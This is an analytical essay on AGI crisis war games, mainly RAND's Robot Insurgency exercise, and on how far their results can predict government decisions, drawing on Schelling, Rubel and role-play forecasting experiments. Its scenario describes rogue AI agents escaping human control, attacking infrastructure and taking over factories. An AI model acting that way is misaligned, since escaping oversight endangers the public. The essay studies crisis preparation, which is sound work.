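# What war games of AGI crises can and cannot predict about governments

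## How AGI crisis games are run

In an AGI crisis game, people play senior officials responding to an imagined emergency involving advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In some games a rival state seems about to build it, while in others AI agents have escaped human control and are attacking power and water systems. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing one of the earliest games in 2018. Since late 2024 the American think tank RAND has run hundreds of them, with serving officials among the players.

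No government has yet had to manage a full-blown AGI crisis, so the games are one of the few places where anyone can watch officials try. How well the players' behavior predicts what a real cabinet would do depends a good deal on what happens during the game and on what happens to the players' advice afterwards.

### Terms and kinds of game

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face simulated consequences. It can consist entirely of talk, as in a tabletop exercise, where players in assigned roles spend a few hours responding to a written scenario. A facilitator runs the exercise, briefing the players and steering the discussion. In a small game, the facilitator usually also handles adjudication, which means deciding what the players' moves lead to. For example, if the player acting as defence secretary orders an attack on a data centre,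 adjudication determines whether the attack works and whether anyone retaliates.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) sort games by size in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. The smallest, the decision game, takes an hour or two. Organisers present a situation and question players about their choices, which usually don't affect how the story continues. Tabletop exercises take longer, and one person can often adjudicate them, sometimes using a matrix to weigh the resources behind each move. Full-scale war games can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan. They often have a "white cell", one or more people whose explicit role is to adjudicate. The longer games produce more detailed information but take up much more of experts' time.

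Some games train their players, and others gather data to answer a question for their organisers. In a training game, organisers can deliberately lead players into trouble to teach them something, but the same steering would spoil the results of a data-gathering game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify data-gathering games using a scheme from the war-gaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels. Some of these games draw out how experts understand a problem, some change the conditions of play to see whether decisions change, some look for new policy options, and some grade players against a standard. Most AGI games mix training with data-gathering, which makes their results harder to interpret.

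Players of AGI games also argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A player who expects a fast takeoff, lasting months or less, sees little time for diplomacy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) notes that some definitions of AGI require only human-level performance at every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly such a system could reach superhuman levels.

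### A run of Robot Insurgency

RAND's AGI games use its "The Day After ..." format, which it had used in studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it in 1995 to information warfare, meaning attacks on the networks that a country depends on. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs in five months, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. The scenario was a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia. The aim was to frame a problem that nobody had yet clearly defined. The organisers looked for agreement among the players on how grave the threat was and did not find it, but views shifted during play. The longer people spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw without concrete solutions. This makes it harder to treat players' opinions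 as typical of officials who have never played.

The AGI version takes two hours, has ten to sixteen players and requires no preparation. Smith and colleagues report on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025 with a mix of officials and analysts. The players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the meeting of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs it. Role-play is light, with players speaking for the interests of an office but not imitating anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players are to assume that politics, technology and known weak points are otherwise much as they are today.

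In turn 1, a subject-matter expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack against self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and no one can say who is behind them. After the players ask questions, the facilitator takes them through their objectives, the courses of action their fictional staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences of each. The material includes military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. The committee must recommend a response to the president.

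Turn 2 begins a week later in game time. The government now knows that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate. The players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator has the players review their turn 1 recommendations. In some sessions, the group also works backwards from the disaster to identify what someone could have done beforehand.

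RAND writes both turns of its game in advance. The committee gets the same news in the second hour whatever it recommends in the first, so nobody needs to adjudicate the players' moves in between. Smith and colleagues call this a tabletop exercise, but it is close to a decision game in the classification that Gruetzemacher and colleagues use. The game can show what people say they would advise after a given briefing, but not how they behave when their own policy has backfired, because their recommendations don't affect what happens next.

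A notetaker records the issues that players discuss, the capabilities they wish they had, the playbooks (plans prepared in advance) they would want, and any needs that the discussion only implies. After the session, RAND analysts who watched it compare notes across runs and publish what recurs. They report that something came up in "all exercises" or in two of them, or that "many participants" held a view, but they give no vote counts. The four runs were not exact repeats, because the team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

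### What the players asked for

The players most wanted to know who was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States had to respond assertively to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States had to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against China while seeking its close help, so players in every run argued for investment in rapid attribution of AI-enabled attacks. They also proposed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including stronger cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of suspect data centres, and plans to neutralise dangerous drones and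 vehicles.

The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive action, even where prevention was itself disruptive.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but all doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. RAND's 1995 players, by contrast, broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, according to Molander and colleagues. The two sets of players were thirty years apart and faced very different scenarios, so the contrast is weak evidence about officials. It may also be partly due to the script, since the 2025 scenario begins with the government already considering a shutdown.

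In turn 2 every group looked for ways to strike back at the AI agents, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, rules of engagement against an opponent that operates in networks, and some account of what goals a rogue AI might have. At least some players in each run argued that only AI-enabled defences could counter such attacks in future. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks that the response would rely on. Two groups discussed what role the public should play but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared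 that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

Most of these findings describe what the players lacked, because RAND set out to learn what issues players were trying to make sense of, what capabilities they wished for and what playbooks someone needed to write. It did not ask what the United States would do. The players' leanings on war or cooperation with China came up incidentally, as conditional statements in a discussion.

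### The main families of games

Robot Insurgency is one of many scenarios. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is 13 or 14 players per run. The total has since grown to "hundreds" of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

Several reports deal with particular scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a game about a $200 billion Chinese drive to reach AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a game in which players faced a pandemic from the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Those players made better biological surveillance and early warning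 their top priority. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. Together with Robot Insurgency, these reports cover 46 runs, a modest part of the "hundreds".

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar games in Europe, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model that the players' government had backed. In turn 2, a freely downloadable rival with the same abilities appeared, which removed the government's leverage over the developer.

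Two other families of games come from outside RAND. Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues help to run, pits teams playing governments and technology companies against one another in a race to advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses tabletop exercises to prepare its published scenarios of the future. It is hard to establish how many exercises the group has run. According to an online walkthrough of *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group widely known, the scenario drew on roughly 25 exercises, but that figure is second-hand and doesn't include later ones.

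| Game | Dates | Format | Runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Day After AGI series, all scenarios | From about late 2024 | Two-hour tabletop exercise in two turns | 52 by October 2025; "hundreds" since | Girven; RAND |
| Two Moonshots | Report October 2025 | As above | 6 | Predd and colleagues |
| Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | As above, 10–16 players | 4 | Smith and colleagues |
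| Viral Uplift | Report April 2026 | As above | 10, with 119 players | Shenk and colleagues |
| Economic and civil society games | April 2025 to May 2026 | Scenario-based tabletop games | 26 | Shenk, Girven and colleagues |
| RAND Europe exercises | Report July 2026 | Two turns, 15–20 officials as cabinet members | 3 | Shamir and colleagues |
| Intelligence Rising | In development from 2018; count covers September 2020 to July 2024 | Rival teams, between four and five hours on average | 43 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
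| AI Futures Project exercise | Before *AI 2027* | Tabletop exercise | Roughly 25 | Walkthrough of *AI 2027* |

Some related games involve AI but not AGI. In July 2026, for example, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a cyber game, which it describes in *Red Kraken*. Members of the House of Representatives played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations played the Chinese government.

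### What the organisers say the games are for

Girven says the goal of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues justify this goal by arguing that the effects of AGI could be so large, and their form is so uncertain, that the US government will probably not deal with them mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to grow out of crises and particular incidents, for which a government can at least make contingency plans. They plan to wait until they have run a single scenario enough times to show trends before judging which policies are best. They also plan to replay Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving the players the rapid attribution they asked for, to learn whether it would help.

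AI companies describe their private exercises in similar terms. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have been gaming out the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company uses its scenarios to prepare and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

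Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *Intelligence Rising* as primarily a teaching game, but also useful for exploring plausible futures, and they want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, the design lets decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, openly aims to predict. Its web page for *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, describes the plan as "a detailed forecast and recommendation" and lists tabletop exercises among the things that informed it.

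Only one of these organisers sets out to forecast, yet readers take all of their results as forecasts, partly because of the organisers' wording. Girven disclaims prediction, but in the same post he writes that each run "adds data" and that the runs form "a growing empirical base". The report by Shenk, Girven and colleagues on the economic games leads with the line that AGI-driven disruptions "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". A hurried reader will take that as a finding about the world, but the evidence for it is what players said in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list "strategic forecasting" among their paper's keywords. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported their work with the observation that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes resort to military action, but the paper describes this as something player teams have done.

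The design of the games also encourages people to treat the results as predictions, so better wording alone would not remove the temptation. Former deputy secretaries play roles much like their old jobs in a scenario set next year, and when four groups in a row ask for a line to Beijing, it looks like a pattern. There is also very little other evidence about how governments would behave in an AGI crisis.

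Preparing for a crisis involves some prediction, whatever the organisers call it. A back channel to Beijing is worth building if a real president would use it, and a shutdown plan helps if the officials in office at the time want to shut things down. RAND's case for the games starts from a forecast that Washington will mostly react to AI crises and seldom legislate ahead of them. But a government can prepare without knowing the odds. It may sensibly rehearse for an attack it considers unlikely, or write a plan for a choice it would make only one time in five. Anyone trying to predict what that government will do needs to know how likely it is to make that choice.

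## What a game result can be evidence for

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players said that the United States would need China's cooperation against rogue AI agents. Readers could draw weaker or stronger conclusions from this result. The weakest is that a US cabinet could turn to Beijing during such an attack. Readers might also infer why officials would do so, perhaps because neither country could lock down its networks alone. A stronger conclusion is that most groups of officials, or nine in ten, would make the same choice. The strongest is a forecast that the president in office during a real attack will call Beijing.

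War games are used to support four kinds of claim, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before. A single group making a choice shows that people can make it. To establish why they made it, organisers need a record of the players' reasoning and some assurance that the game did not create those reasons. To estimate how often groups make that choice, they need many runs, with groups that do not influence one another. To forecast what a particular government will do, they need all of this, plus evidence that choices in games tend to match what governments do. War gamers have disagreed for more than sixty years about how many of these claims a game can support.

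### The 1964 argument at RAND

RAND developed the free-form crisis game in the mid-1950s. Players write their moves in ordinary prose, and a control group judges the results instead of applying a rulebook. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, gives most of the credit to the economist Thomas Schelling and claims a small role for himself. In 1964 Schelling, William Jones and Robert Levine argued about the method in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail, according to A Horse of Peas' gaming blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine was the critic, although Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, list him among the participants in RAND's crisis games of the time. He thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

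A Horse of Peas summarises Levine's case, which has three premises. The first is that players spend hours inside one scenario, so it comes to feel more real than the possibilities they never explored, and a plausible scenario starts to seem probable. The second is that the scenario is "ersatz history", which departs greatly from present events, and the players are "ersatz people", who do not share the characteristics of the officials they simulate. Levine thought the resulting biases bad enough to spoil games even as a source of hypotheses. The third is that people who only read the report may mistake a result for a confirmed policy conclusion. If the language allows that reading, he wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

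Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by writing that a designer could start from the day's newspapers and add only future equipment. The Arab-Israeli conflict and the Greek-Turkish quarrel over Cyprus had already lasted for years and would probably still be going on in 1970. He claimed only that such scenarios were better than the alternatives he could think of, such as re-fighting the last war.

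RAND's designers followed much the same method for Robot Insurgency. In an AGI game, though, the equipment is what people disagree about. Jones could expect the Cyprus dispute to continue because it had a long history, but a designer has no such history to help decide whether AI agents could start taking over factories within a week. Levine's objection is therefore stronger against AGI games than against the games he knew.

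Schelling defended games on different grounds. By his definition, a game has at least two separate decision centres, and neither knows what the other is planning. This separation produces misunderstandings, bluffs, bargaining and doubt about what the other side has already done. A lone analyst or a team working together cannot produce these. Schelling called the general point an "impossibility theorem" in a 1987 essay, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things that would never occur to him* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes at length. However rigorous or imaginative analysts are, some moves will never occur to them, and an opponent may make one of these.

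He also thought games could help judge how obvious an idea is. Someone who hides a face in a drawing cannot tell how hard it is to find, because they cannot stop seeing it. They can only find out by showing the drawing to somebody else.

These are good arguments for games with opposing teams, but they apply only in part to RAND's AGI series. In Robot Insurgency all the players sit on one committee, and China exists only in the briefing papers, so there is no second team to misread a signal or surprise the players. The briefing also suggests a shutdown, so the players' interest in one doesn't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. Intelligence Rising has rival teams, which makes it closer to what Schelling had in mind.

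Robert Rubel, who chaired the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that an event was not truly a war game if its only data are what participants said. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", and Rubel would give its results less weight.

Schelling's defence also does not answer Levine's point about readers. Even if a game surprises everyone in the room, its report can mislead people who were not there.

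### What could happen, and why

One run can be enough to reveal a danger. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet gamed their plan of attack. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on the island. Rubel writes that the planners seem to have ignored the question because the plan depended on surprise and they had no time to start again. They did not add searches in the sector where the American ships might be. The Americans did ambush the Japanese carriers, and sank four of them. The planners could have seen that a few more search flights were worthwhile without knowing the odds of an ambush.

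But the players' choices are not evidence that the scenario could happen. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political exercises for senior officials at MIT from the late 1950s, made this point in a 1984 article that A Horse of Peas quotes. He wrote that by the time play starts, the designer has already made the "controlling prediction" by choosing the situation the players face. Robot Insurgency provides evidence about what people would advise if AI agents took over factories, but not about whether AI agents could take them over.

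Some findings require no inference about the future. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. This was a fact about the rules, and the agency could act on it right away. The most solid result from Robot Insurgency is similarly that the players did not know how to carry out the shutdown they wanted. The notetaker could observe this directly, though someone elsewhere in the government may know how.

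Several war gamers think games are mainly valuable for revealing players' reasons. Jacquelyn Schneider directs the war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The institution's explainer, PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), argues that games can show "why and how one outcome or another occurred" but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call such findings "process-oriented inferences", such as which intelligence sources players discount or whether working in a team makes people more or less aggressive. They consider the debrief essential because players explain their reasoning there. They argue that a game in which AI models replace the players yields data only about the models.

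The reasons players give for their decisions can also be products of the game. Averch and Lavin describe three RAND games about crises in Europe, in which the control group also played all the smaller countries. In one game, the American team heard that a key country had not replied to a diplomatic note, while the Soviet team heard that the same country was wavering. The Americans drew conclusions from the silence and acted on them. The Soviet team told the control group that it was willing to accept American terms. Both teams had inferred wrongly, because the control group was steering the country to prolong the crisis. Each team could have given a sensible account of its reasoning in a debrief, but that reasoning rested on behavior the control group had created for its own convenience.

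Readers can at least judge whether the players' reasons would apply in a real crisis, without assuming that the players are typical of anyone. In the same games, for example, the American teams argued over whether to escalate in the smallest possible steps or in large jumps. Small steps gave the opponent more chances to back down, but they also made American behaviour predictable in places where the Soviet Union had the local military advantage and could match each step.

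An explanation that holds outside the game also implies a prediction, so explaining and predicting are not fully separate. Rubel accepts this, arguing that knowledge from a game is useful to a commander only if it points to causes and effects that will operate in a real war. He calls such knowledge "indicative" because so many accidents shape a war that no game can be truly predictive. The predictions that follow from explanations are conditional. For example, if uncertainty about who had attacked kept Robot Insurgency's players from settling on a policy towards China, groups that learn the attacker's identity early should settle on one sooner. RAND's planned replay with rapid attribution could test this prediction for players, but it could not show whether a president would behave the same way.

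### How often it would happen

Organisers who have run a game several times naturally start counting how often each result comes up, but Rubel is wary of this. He describes a large military organisation that pooled the results of many games and gave more weight to the most frequent ones. Those results were mostly the opinions of senior experts. The same experts tended to attend game after game, so anyone with a favourite theme could make it look like a recurring finding.

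Pooling results from different games can also mislead. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. One game is meant to test the ships, while in the other the umpires sink them deliberately to see how commanders handle the reports. Adding up the losses would reveal nothing about the ships. He recommends combining findings into a fuller picture of the problem and attaching no significance to how many times something happened.

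Jones was more permissive. He thought analysts could do a "crude form" of counting across similar games, once they had checked each finding for relevance to the real world. But he also saw that the runs are hard to compare, because people who play repeatedly learn from one game to the next, and new players bring different knowledge and approach the problem differently.

Suppose that these difficulties did not exist, and that every run was an independent draw from the same pool of players. Even then, a handful of runs would leave the rate very uncertain. Let p be the share of all possible groups that would make some choice. The chance that none of n groups makes it is (1 − p) to the power n. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing no cases is the 95% upper bound, and solving for it gives:

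p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four runs the bound is about 53%. If no group in Robot Insurgency had recommended, say, a strike on a foreign data centre, as many as half of all such groups might still recommend one, because a choice that half of all groups would make has a one in sixteen chance of not appearing in four runs.

The same reasoning applies when every group makes the same choice. With n runs, the 95% lower bound on the rate of that choice is 0.05^(1/n), or about 47% for four runs. All four groups wanted China's cooperation, but that result is compatible with slightly more than half of such groups not wanting it.

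In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider describes a series of war games on cyberattacks and nuclear command that ran for three years, with 580 players in about 115 teams. Most Pentagon games take place only once, or once a year.

| Game | Runs or teams | Highest plausible rate if a choice never appears | Lowest plausible rate if it always appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 53% | 47% |
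| Two Moonshots | 6 | 39% | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 26% | 74% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 7% | 93% |
| Schneider's cyber and nuclear series | About 115 | 3% | 97% |

An organiser needs 59 runs of one scenario to get the upper bound below 5%. The 52 RAND runs that Girven counted covered nine scenarios.

The figures in the table are also best cases, because they treat runs as independent. Runs of one game share designers, briefing papers and often facilitators, and any bias from these affects every group in the same direction. If this made the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising only as informative as ten independent ones, the upper bound would rise from 7% to 26%. RAND's small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs create a different problem, because the four groups were not all answering quite the same question.

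The largest limitation is that the rate describes only people like those who accepted an invitation to play, given this scenario and this briefing. A thousand runs could measure that rate almost perfectly, but they would not show whether it applies to the people who hold office when a crisis comes.

### What a particular government will do

To forecast a particular government's decision from a game, one first has to know what the players thought they were doing. Schelling noted in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* that organisers may ask players to act as they believe a country would act, or as they believe it ought to act in its own interest. The answers can differ a great deal. An official may think a call to Beijing is wise but believe the president would never make it. RAND's committee must recommend a response to the president, which is closer to asking what the country ought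 to do.

Jones advised against building a game around particular leaders, because players would disagree so much about how those leaders would behave. He preferred scenarios with states and organisations as the actors, but the decision in an AGI crisis may depend heavily on one person.

A game result can shift a forecast, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a president would order a national shutdown at 20%, and a group playing the president's advisers then recommends one. Suppose also that this recommendation has a 60% probability if the real president would order a shutdown and a 40% probability if the president would not. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375. That converts to a probability of 0.375 divided by 1.375, or about 27%,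 so the forecaster should still expect no shutdown.

Repeating the calculation for each run is valid only if each group provides new evidence. If four groups recommended a shutdown, multiplying the odds by 1.5 four times would raise the forecast from 20% to 56%. But when all four have read the same briefing and the same prepared options, the later runs may add very little, and the right answer could be close to the 27% that a single run gives.

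Unanimity can be a sign that a game result is weak evidence. If nearly every group recommends a shutdown whatever the real president would do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly change. A recommendation that splits the players may be more informative, provided the split is related to how real governments divide.

The figure of 1.5 is only an illustration. To measure the ratio, researchers would need a set of real crises and a game about each one, played by people who did not know how the crisis had ended. The researchers would then compare how often players chose an action when the government had taken it with how often they chose it when the government had not. In 1964, Averch and Lavin recommended comparing moves in games with moves in real crises as a way to develop theories.

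A comparison would need about 97 cases of each kind, or nearly 200 crises, to distinguish a 60% rate from a 40% rate by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). There have been no full-blown AGI crises to include, so a forecaster has to use a ratio from other kinds of conflict, where experimenters have checked role-play against real decisions, and hope that it also applies to AGI crises.

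Single successes are weak evidence that war games can predict events. The Pentagon's Sigma games of the 1960s explored the war in Vietnam, and in 1964 the players included the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schneider says in the Hoover interview that these games "predicted the future", although elsewhere her institution denies that games do this. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, says the games' findings stayed much the same as players and designs changed. The 1962 game had already produced the warning that American troops, once in such a war, "will be there for some time".

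That is an impressive record, but much of what Sigma got right was the course of the war, and those predictions came largely from the control group's judgements about bombing, public opinion and the Viet Cong. The players' step-by-step escalation resembled later American policy, but some of the players were themselves making that policy. For a likelihood ratio, this counts as one case in which a game and a government agreed. Calculating the ratio also requires counting the games whose players escalated when the real government held back, and people have much less reason to remember those.

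## Role-play forecasts checked against real decisions

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, had people role-play real conflicts with the parties disguised, without knowing how the conflicts had ended. They then compared each group's decision with the one the real parties had made, counting wrong forecasts as well as correct ones. None of the conflicts involved AI, and only one was between governments. But the experiments directly test predictive validity, which is how closely game outcomes match what the real actors do in the simulated situation.

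### Acting out a conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with two other ways of forecasting decisions in six conflicts. Some participants, mostly students, read an account of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a short list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same but could use any theory they found helpful. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts.

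The role-players were also mostly students. Each received one role, such as union negotiator or finance director, and read it before reading about the conflict. The groups then improvised, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. They matched the result to an option on the same list.

Averaged across the six conflicts, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% of the game theorists' forecasts and 28% of those made by unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time. The role-play figure comes from 158 forecasts by 933 players.

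Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, pointed out that one of the six cases, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its own products, had no opposing party. Without that case, the game theorists fell to 28%, the same as chance, while role-play scored 61%.

Other commentators suggested that game theory might suit different kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgment for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, including a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. He also made corrections, dropping the drug case and one ambiguous forecast, and giving half marks for an option that covered two possible decisions in one conflict. The half marks cut the game theorists' score on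 that conflict from 31% to 23%.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% (14) |
| Football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% (10) |
| Manufacturer proposes selling through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% (12) |
| Hostile telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% (10) |
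| Managers split over new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% (17) |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% (10) |
| Iraq and Syria near war over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% (10) |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% (22) |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% (105) |

Role-play did best in every row. When Green used the groups' most common decision as the forecast for each conflict, the forecast was right in seven of eight cases.

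The result is less precise than the number of groups, 105, suggests, because all the groups working on a conflict used the same script. Treating the eight conflicts as the sample gives a 95% range of roughly 45% to 79% for average accuracy, which is wide but still well above chance.

Asking experts, the usual alternative to role-play, worked badly. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, sent the same eight conflicts to specialists in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management. The specialists' forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for novices, and specialists with five or more years' experience did slightly worse than those with less.

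Green's figures also give a rough idea of how far a game result should move a forecast. Suppose a list has four options, and role-players choose the right one 62% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three. Each wrong option then attracts about 13% of groups, so a group is nearly five times as likely to choose an option if it is right than if it is wrong. A forecaster who gave a national shutdown a 20% chance, then saw one group choose it, should raise that to about 55%, compared with 27% under the illustrative ratio of 1.5 used earlier.

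Green and Armstrong are not neutral judges of the method, though. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected the earlier role-play results for four of the first six conflicts. He also arranged for the journal to accept Green's 2002 paper, provided that Green reasonably answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong doubted that researchers who expected role-play to do best had nudged players towards the right answer, but he wanted someone who favoured game theory to repeat the study. Green made the same request in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002). The follow-up studies described here all came from Green and Armstrong.

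### From pay disputes to an AGI crisis

Much of the benefit of role-play seems to come from having people act out the opposing parties' roles together. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. The naval group got 31% of their forecasts right and the students 33%, barely better than the 28% expected by chance. When groups acted out the roles, accuracy was 60%.

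This is a problem for Robot Insurgency. Nobody in it plays China, so the players' statements about what Beijing would accept are closer to role thinking than to role-play.

The drug company case gives some support to RAND's approach, since it also involved one committee deciding alone. Of 83 forecasts from role-played board meetings, 76% matched the real decision, against 20% for chance and 34% for unaided judgement. The game theorists did better, at 84%. But this is a single case, and Armstrong had invented some details to make it obvious how extreme the case was.

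Of the eight conflicts, the water dispute between Iraq and Syria most resembles a standoff over AGI. Both countries were massing troops on their border while Saudi Arabia tried to mediate, and nine of the ten role-playing groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. Half the students who only read about the dispute also got it right, so it may have been an easy case. The two governments could also bargain over something they both understood. The two sides in a race to AGI may disagree about what they are racing towards, and the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency do not communicate at all.

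The short lists of options helped every method. Each list had three to six entries, and Green and Armstrong compiled six of the eight after the conflict had ended, so they could make sure that something close to the real decision was included. Officials writing options for an AGI crisis could not be sure of that, and Schelling's point about moves that never occur to anyone applies to them too. Still, hindsight in the lists does not seem to explain role-play's success. Role-players scored 60% in the football dispute and 82% in the nursing dispute, the two conflicts with lists written beforehand.

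The options could also be a loose match for the real decisions. Green asked five people to rate how well each option described what had really happened. For three conflicts, including the one over water, most of them thought no option matched completely. In an AGI crisis, the missing details could matter a great deal, because "cooperate with China" might mean a phone call or a joint shutdown of data centres.

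Groups of students predicted decisions by executives, union leaders and governments despite not resembling any of them, which counts against Levine's complaint about "ersatz people". Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, likewise found that student and expert players produced similar results in games about international crises. When Green assigned "natural leaders" and "quantitative analysis experts" to suitable roles in the steel dispute, accuracy hardly changed.

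But students know something about conflict from their own lives, since most people have haggled, felt underpaid or tried to save face. The forecasting researcher George Wright suggested that role-play makes people see the relevance of such experience, according to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). If he is right, the method should work less well where nobody has relevant experience, as with AI agents taking over factories. It might still work for ordinary quarrels inside a crisis, such as two departments fighting over who is in charge.

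The same post reports an objection by another commentator, Bolton, that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory. Whoever writes the roles has to decide who the parties are and what each wants. Green could check these choices with people who had taken part, but the designer of an AGI game has no participants to ask. The chief negotiator in the nurses' dispute read Green's description and considered it fair and accurate.

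Green tested forecasting from precedents in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, asking experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how close they were and note how they had ended. The forecasts were 46% accurate, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody has direct experience of a close analogy to a full-blown AGI crisis. Role-play lets people work out a response to an unprecedented event, although Green and Armstrong did not test it on anything so unfamiliar.

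### Vietnam, 1964

War games about real wars are seldom tested this way. The usual evidence is a single success, and the Sigma games are the best-known example.

Sigma I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the Hoover Institution's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, its purpose was to test strategies that the United States was proposing for an escalating conflict. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press account in the CIA's files, describes a game that year in which General Earle Wheeler, then the Army's chief of staff, led the team playing North Vietnam. The former State Department official Robert H. Johnson recalled that, in the game, Hanoi sent more troops south instead of giving in to American pressure. The game ended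 with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

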